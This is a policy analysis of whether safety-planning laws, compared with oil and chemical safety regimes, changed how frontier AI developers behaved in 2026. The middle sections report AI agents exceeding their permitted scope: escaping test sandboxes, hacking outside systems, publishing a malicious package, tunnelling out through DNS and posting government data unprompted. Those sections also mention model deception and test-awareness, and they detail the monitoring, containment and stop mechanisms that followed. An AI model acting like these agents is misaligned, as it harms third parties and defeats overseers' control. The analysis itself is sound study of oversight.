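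The main weakness is that the results depend on figures the factories report themselves. A planning law might lead a factory to change how it estimates its releases, or to cut its use of a chemical just enough to avoid having to report it. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, another study of these programmes, notes that closer monitoring can push reported releases up or down, depending on whether regulators can verify the reports. States that pass planning laws may also differ in other ways, such as having voters who care more about pollution.

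### Safety cases for oil platforms

In 1988 an explosion on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, killed 167 people. Britain had relied on detailed rules that encouraged companies to tick boxes. In 1992 it replaced this approach with a duty to write a safety case, a document in which an operator identifies the major hazards on an installation and shows that it has reduced the risks as far as reasonably practicable.

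The duty has more force than the duties in SB 53 or Article 55. After a transitional period ended in November 1995, operators could not legally run an installation unless HSE, the British safety regulator, had accepted its safety case.

An official evaluation in 1995 estimated that the regime had already reduced the average risk to a worker by about 70%. But the estimate came from a sample of the operators' own figures, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges*. The industry's spending is better evidence that companies did more than write documents. Carrying out all the recommendations of the inquiry into the disaster cost the industry £2.3–2.6 billion, and about 80% of that went on hardware. Not all of this spending was due to the safety case, because some of the recommendations concerned other rules.

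Acheampong, Phimister and Kemp, in *What Difference has the Cullen Report made?*, looked for a longer-term effect. Explosions are too rare to analyse, so they counted leaks of oil and gas, which can cause explosions. After allowing for the age, type and location of the installations, they found that leaks fell by 3.2% a year from 1995 to 2011, or about 40% over the whole period.

They attribute the fall partly to the safety-case regime, but their own figures make this uncertain. The data start after the rules changed, so there is no earlier baseline, and every British installation had the same duty, so there is no comparison group. The downward trend is no longer statistically significant once the analysis includes the price of oil. The fall also came late. The leak rate stayed within about 8% of its 1995 level from 1996 to 2004 and fell clearly only after that, to about 40% below that level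 in 2008. (The estimate for 2011 is nearly five times the 1995 level, which looks like a problem with the data.) A rule from 1992 may take years to improve old platforms, but something else that happened in the 2000s could explain the fall equally well.

Other evaluations haven't settled whether safety cases work. Ali (2019), in a doctoral thesis on their use at a drilling company, wrote that three decades after the disaster nobody had established their effectiveness. The industry's trade associations helped with the research for the UK government's review of the 2015 version of the rules, which makes a favourable finding less persuasive.

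Chemical plants have similar duties. *Management-Based Strategies* (Coglianese and Nash, 2006) describes an American law and an industry programme, Responsible Care, that both focus on how managers deal with accident risks. Under Responsible Care, managers assess what could go wrong, write an emergency plan and train their staff, but they don't have to use any particular technology or reach a set level of safety. Major accidents at any one plant are rare, so these duties are as hard to evaluate by their results as the offshore rules.

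### What planning duties could do for AI

A planning law helps most when managers have never looked closely at a problem. The main Western AI developers had safety staff and written risk frameworks before SB 53 or Article 55 applied, so they have probably already found many of the easy improvements. Internal use may be an exception. OpenAI's leaders didn't understand early signs of what its agents were doing in 2026, and a duty to examine the risk from internal use could still reveal simple things to fix.

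The effect might not fade in AI as it did in factories. A factory may run much the same process for years, whereas a developer keeps training more capable models that bring new dangers and new chances to reduce them, so regular planning could stay useful for longer. But the plan also becomes outdated sooner. SB 53 requires only a yearly review, and by then the developer may have trained several new models under an outdated plan.

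Unlike large developers under SB 53, factories in Massachusetts didn't have to publish their plans or carry them out, and this difference could matter more than either of these points. A factory manager could write down an ambitious idea without much legal risk. California can penalise a large developer that writes such an idea into its framework and doesn't follow through, so the developer has a reason to leave it out. The EU's confidential reports to the AI Office are closer to the Massachusetts model and may be franker.

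AI regulators could copy the British offshore industry's system of leak reporting, although its benefits are unproven. From 1992 to 2012, operators reported 4,294 leaks, of which 192 were major. Such records let a regulator see which installations leak most before one explodes. The closest equivalent in AI is an agent that gets out of its test environment or gains access to someone else's system. SB 53 usually doesn't require developers to report such events because they seldom injure anyone, but they may be the only AI safety failures common enough to produce useful statistics.

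## What developers have changed since the duties applied

Too few companies train frontier models for the kind of statistical comparison that researchers made of mines and factories. The next best method is to look for the most likely cause of each change a developer has made since mid-2025, using its timing, the company's explanation, and the conduct of rivals with the same legal duties.

SB 53 and the EU AI Act clearly changed the documents developers write. It is harder to tell whether they changed developers' practices, because most of the big changes of 2026 came soon after AI agents had broken into other people's systems, and may have been responses to those break-ins.

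### Documents that follow the law

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is the easiest change to explain, since OpenAI states that it wrote the document to meet the requirements of frontier AI laws. The board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversees systemic risk for the EU. When OpenAI materially changes the framework, it publishes a justification within 30 days, the deadline in SB 53. It also promises to update its report on a model if the grounds for accepting the model's risk no longer hold, but only for models subject to the EU AI Act. This limit suggests that OpenAI adopted the rule because of the Act, since it would probably have applied a voluntary rule to all its models.

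OpenAI's framework goes little further than the laws. It covers models the company has released, and covers internal use only "in some cases", where a model might evade the company's oversight. SB 53 mentions the same risk where it requires developers to address internal use.

The laws are less responsible for the practice of publishing such documents. OpenAI (2025) dates its Preparedness Framework to December 2023, and twelve developers had published a risk framework by December 2025, the month before SB 53 took effect. Companies were also publishing system cards long before they were required to. SB 53's main contribution is that large developers can no longer choose to stop publishing.

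### Promises to pause

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index rates nine leading AI companies twice a year. According to KQED, the edition current in July 2026 found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models approached certain red lines, even as they publicly suggested they were open to pausing.

SB 53 could have contributed to these retreats by making firm promises riskier. But Anthropic's promise was in a voluntary policy outside its legal framework, and the company blamed competition. Competition is a likelier cause than the law, and it would also explain why four rivals moved in the same direction.

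By July 2026, the leading developers had scaled back their promises to pause work, but within weeks OpenAI and Anthropic had both paused some of their work.

### The pauses of July and August

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack on Hugging Face, and soon halts its riskiest research jobs |
| 23 July | Anthropic begins to search its own test records |
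| 30 July | Anthropic announces three breaches and suspends some hacking tests |
| 2 August | The AI Office gains its enforcement powers |
| 7 August | OpenAI announces that it is slowing work on Astra |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces that it paused some training for two weeks |
| 24 August | The AI Office sends its first formal requests |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts its largest training run |
| 1 September | News outlets report that Anthropic paused some training |
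| 20 September | OpenAI stops training and testing its most capable models |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the fullest account of the August pause. Right after the breach, OpenAI stopped research jobs in which a frontier model could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then let the jobs resume one at a time, once each was secure enough. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and held back its largest planned run for longer.

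OpenAI also changed how it monitors training. Before the breach, it concentrated on the work it considered riskiest and did not monitor every run in which a model used tools. Under the new system, detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and available reasoning. If a serious alert reaches OpenAI's staff and they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to stop the job.

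OpenAI estimates that monitoring a model adds about 20% to the computing cost of running it. A developer that spends $1 billion a year running monitored models would therefore spend another $200 million on monitoring, which is 200 times the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53. Fear of that penalty can't explain such a large expense, though fear of an EU fine might.

The breach is the best explanation for the two-week pause. OpenAI had trained models under SB 53 for more than six months without monitoring every run, and began doing so within weeks of the attack. It cites the breach and Astra's hacking ability as its reasons and mentions no law. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) and Fortune (2026) also link the pause to the breach, although both rely at least partly on OpenAI's account.

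A written plan seems to have influenced OpenAI's decision to slow work on Astra. On 7 August the company announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached "Critical" hacking capability. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as its Preparedness Framework required. The framework requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), this may be the first public case of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically because of its hacking ability.

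It is probably also the best evidence that a risk framework can change what a frontier developer does, but the framework was the voluntary one. OpenAI had left this rule out of the document it wrote for California, and in August it announced that it would put its new safeguards into the Preparedness Framework as well, where the state will find them harder to enforce. SB 53 may have helped a little indirectly, by banning false statements about how a company manages risk.

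The framework may also have had force only because of the breach. In February, OpenAI had interpreted an unclear line of the same document in its own favour and launched GPT-5.3-Codex. In August, it applied a stricter line to Astra on preliminary evidence. The clearer wording in August partly explains the change, but OpenAI also had much less to gain from a generous reading of its own rules just after its agents had attacked another firm.

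### What Anthropic found when it looked

*5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that Anthropic began reviewing its hacking tests on 23 July, prompted by OpenAI's announcement two days earlier. In one incident it found, a Claude model had published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded. In another, a model had scanned about 9,000 targets.

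Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. But the connection was on because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026). Two of the three affected organisations didn't know about the intrusions until Anthropic told them.

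Anthropic suspended every hacking test that might reach the public internet. It resumed external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models about a month later with new safeguards, according to The News International's *Anthropic resumes external AI model testing after security breach incidents* (2026). Nolan's *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) reports that Anthropic also paused some reinforcement learning. The company had said earlier that it would not need to pause as long as it followed its safety guardrails, according to Mills and Sabin's *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

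Anthropic had the evidence in its own records but searched for it only after its rival OpenAI had announced a breach, so the cause of the search is unusually clear. This supports the argument for disclosure duties only where the disclosure is public. If OpenAI had only sent OES a confidential report, Anthropic might not have started looking, and two organisations might still not know that an AI model had been in their systems.

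SB 53 gave Google, Meta and xAI the same duties as OpenAI and Anthropic at the same time. If those duties had caused the pauses, similar pauses should have appeared at all five companies, probably around January. Most of the publicly recorded pauses were at OpenAI and Anthropic, and they came just after each company found its own models in other people's systems.

The comparison is imperfect because Meta also revealed incidents of this kind, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. A company can also pause a training run without telling anyone, so Google or xAI may have done more than outsiders know.

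### The September pause and the new containment rules

OpenAI stopped training again in September. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that the decision came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites during the summer. In one case, an agent found public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet without being told to. Bad publicity seems a plausible cause of the pause, based on this account.

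OpenAI's later account, *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November, suggests a different reason for the pause. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 summarises it in detail in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The pause ran from 20 September to 1 October. On 20 September, an agent in a training exercise had found a way to send a question to an outside chatbot through DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. If these dates are right, the pause began five days before the disclosure about federal websites, so publicity can explain only when OpenAI announced the pause.

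The incident also tested the monitoring that OpenAI had introduced in August. The system flagged the agent within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later. But OpenAI stopped the job only after two and a half hours, a delay that outsiders know about only because OpenAI described it. Staff were supposed to stop a job if they couldn't dismiss a serious alert within 30 minutes, so OpenAI seems to have missed its own target, unless it gave this alert a lower priority.

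By November, OpenAI was training its frontier models offline. Each job runs in a restricted environment inside a separate virtual machine, and another barrier cuts the computing cluster off from the internet. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models continually attack these barriers to find weaknesses. A central "Control Room" can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, even if the researcher's program has no stop function. The system helps only if people decide quickly to give that order.

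A model must also pass a safety review before OpenAI's staff can use it in their ordinary work, and again before release. Staff use greatly changes the risk because the model can then reach the internet, the company's source code and its internal messages. SB 53 requires large developers to describe in their frameworks how they review risk assessments and safeguards when deciding to release a model or use it extensively internally. The law may therefore have encouraged these reviews, though it sets no standard for passing them.

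During the pause, OpenAI also proposed a stricter rule for model training. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls a full safety case an "aspirational north star" for now. OpenAI's own committees oversee its decisions, whereas British oil operators need a regulator to accept their safety case.

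OpenAI has given outsiders a larger role in checking its work. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced a programme that places assessors from Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire inside the company to examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. This is a real change from August, when OpenAI made METR and Redwood Research agree not to examine how well its safeguards had worked. The programme also has rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication.

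Apart from the safety reviews, these measures go well beyond SB 53, which requires neither offline training nor outside assessors. The Code of Practice comes closer because it calls for sandboxes and independent evaluation, but it is unclear whether it applies to unreleased research models. There is strong evidence that the breaches prompted the containment rules, because OpenAI says it tightened them after the July attack and each barrier addresses a way in which an agent got out. The evidence is weaker for the embedded assessors, whom OpenAI may also have invited to satisfy the White House, its critics or the AI Office.

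### Models that came late, with limits, or not at all

OpenAI delayed Astra and then restricted it. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), only a small group of testers could use Astra's most advanced hacking abilities at first, and access would then widen through a programme for defenders called Daybreak Blue. Other customers got a more cautious model. In tests designed to get round its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

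OpenAI also based a new test on the Hugging Face breach, giving models very hard hacking tasks and leaving tempting targets in the surrounding systems. In tests that imitated the original exercise, GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards on its public version, went after those targets 56% of the time, and Astra never did. Astra can notice when it is being tested, so its result is weaker evidence of how it would behave elsewhere, but the difference between the models is too large to dismiss.

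OpenAI believes, from testing afterwards, that the safeguards on its public models in July would have prevented the breach, but it had left them off during an internal test. A law requiring better safeguards for customers would therefore not have helped, though it might have helped if the law had covered internal testing.

On 28 September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had abandoned the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of its standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal mentioned more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

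Bad test results are the obvious cause of this decision, which is the clearest example of a developer acting on a result before an accident. The law may have supported the decision. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI promises not to release a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable unless it adds enough safeguards, and California can enforce that promise. The Code has a similar rule. But OpenAI decides what risk is acceptable under its own framework, so it could probably have approved the launch, though the breaches had given it good reasons not to.

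OpenAI limited Astra's hacking abilities according to who the user was, and described no separate rules for Europe. This lack of a regional difference is only weak evidence against an effect of EU law. If the law had been the main cause, a company might have delayed or restricted the model only in Europe. But a developer trains a model once for the whole world, so a safeguard it builds for European officials can easily end up protecting everyone.

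### Customers, staff and politicians

Customers do not seem to have pushed OpenAI towards caution. About a week after Astra's release, and less than two months after the Hugging Face breach, the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because so many people were using the model (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). Business customers may have asked harder questions in private, but the public evidence resembles the Home Depot result, in which shoppers stayed after a large theft of card numbers.

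A company might also pause training for a less flattering reason: computing power is short, and it can use the freed chips to serve customers. This can't explain the August pause, which OpenAI announced before it released Astra, but it might have made the September pause less costly.

Staff probably had more influence. Siddiqui connects OpenAI's growing caution with resignations and former researchers' warnings, which had spread widely online. In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees that the company might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals. No joint pause followed that month, and OpenAI stopped its own training only after the incident of 20 September. Staff pressure may have made that decision easier, but there is little evidence that it would have been enough on its own.

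Politicians also pressed companies throughout these months. TechSpot's *OpenAI slows AI development after rogue agents raise alarms* reports that Senator Bernie Sanders was threatening action in the Senate at the time of the August slowdown. On 4 September the legislators behind the California, New York and Illinois laws asked leading developers to negotiate a voluntary agreement to limit the pace of development, with independent checks. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) quotes the legislators as expecting AI to advance faster than governments can act.

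### Federal reviews and the White House Accord

The US government can also influence developers by testing models before release. Its testers examined GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, and OpenAI published some of their findings in the system card. Neither SB 53 nor Article 55 requires developers to submit to a federal review. *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, an OpenAI policy paper from after the breach, calls for governments to strengthen the public institutions that evaluate models before release. The delays of 2026 are hard to attribute to federal reviews, since OpenAI says its own tests and breaches caused them.

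The White House Accord had a more visible effect. On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, the parent of xAI, signed voluntary commitments with President Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes an agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. It had no deadlines. After a meeting with the administration's AI task force in December, the companies accepted some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

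- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, hire an outside auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will "aim to" hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

Six companies accepted these same dates after the same meeting, which is strong evidence that the dates came from the White House. The commitments are modest. Stan points out that they set no deadline for finishing the audit, so a company can hire an auditor on 31 December and keep its promise even if the audit takes two years. Each company also writes its own minimum standards. By contrast, the vetoed SB 1047 would have required an audit every year.

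State law may have made the companies more willing to accept auditors. Illinois had already passed the first American law to require outside safety audits, according to KTVU, so the developers it covered would have needed auditors anyway. The threat of a federal law may have helped too. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding.

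The White House can plausibly take credit for the auditors, but not for OpenAI's pauses, because the administration did not want companies to slow down. Three days before the accord, Condon quoted Trump as saying that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

### Were companies preparing for enforcement?

All this evidence could also be explained by companies changing their conduct because they expected a regulator to act, which can happen long before it fines anyone. If so, the incidents may have affected only the timing of changes that the EU AI Act and SB 53 were already encouraging.

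The timing is consistent with this. OpenAI announced its August measures soon after the AI Office gained the power to fine it, and both OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their breaches before they told the public. The possible EU penalties are also large enough to justify costly monitoring. In August the office asked developers how they contained their models, so OpenAI knew what interested officials when it designed its later rules.

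California's law gave OpenAI a reason to fix its containment as well. The Frontier Governance Framework, published two months before the breach, states that "model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default", meaning that models normally can't send data out. In July, OpenAI could argue that this described its usual arrangements and that a flaw had caused them to fail. After one or two more escapes, a court might find that argument harder to accept.

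OpenAI's silence about the law doesn't prove much either. Lawyers still dispute whether the EU AI Act covers internal research, so explaining the August pause as a step towards complying with Article 55 would have weakened OpenAI's defence.

How developers behaved before the powers began gives the explanation less support. In May, OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model that could find and exploit security flaws, while Anthropic's talks with the AI Office had not produced access to its Mythos model. According to LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, a Commission spokesperson said the Commission would make sure to get access, if needed, once its powers began in August. Both companies expected the same powers but behaved differently. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to cooperate, since it could present itself to European institutions as the alternative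 to Anthropic.

The details of the pauses are a bigger problem for this explanation. Anthropic searched its records because of OpenAI's announcement, although it could have done so at any time to prepare for August. OpenAI's most expensive changes concern unreleased research models, where the EU's duties are least certain. A company that mainly feared the AI Office would probably have started with the models it sells in Europe.

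The breaches probably determined when OpenAI and Anthropic acted, and the evidence for this is strong. The prospect of enforcement may have affected how thorough they were and how much they told officials, but the evidence for this is only suggestive, because a company trying to prevent another breach would have done many of the same things as one trying to impress a regulator.

Internal records could distinguish the two motives. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices after the incidents. The companies will write these accounts themselves, knowing they could be fined. California's Attorney General can demand the messages that OpenAI's staff sent in July, which would show whether engineers had stopped the research jobs before anyone asked what the law required.
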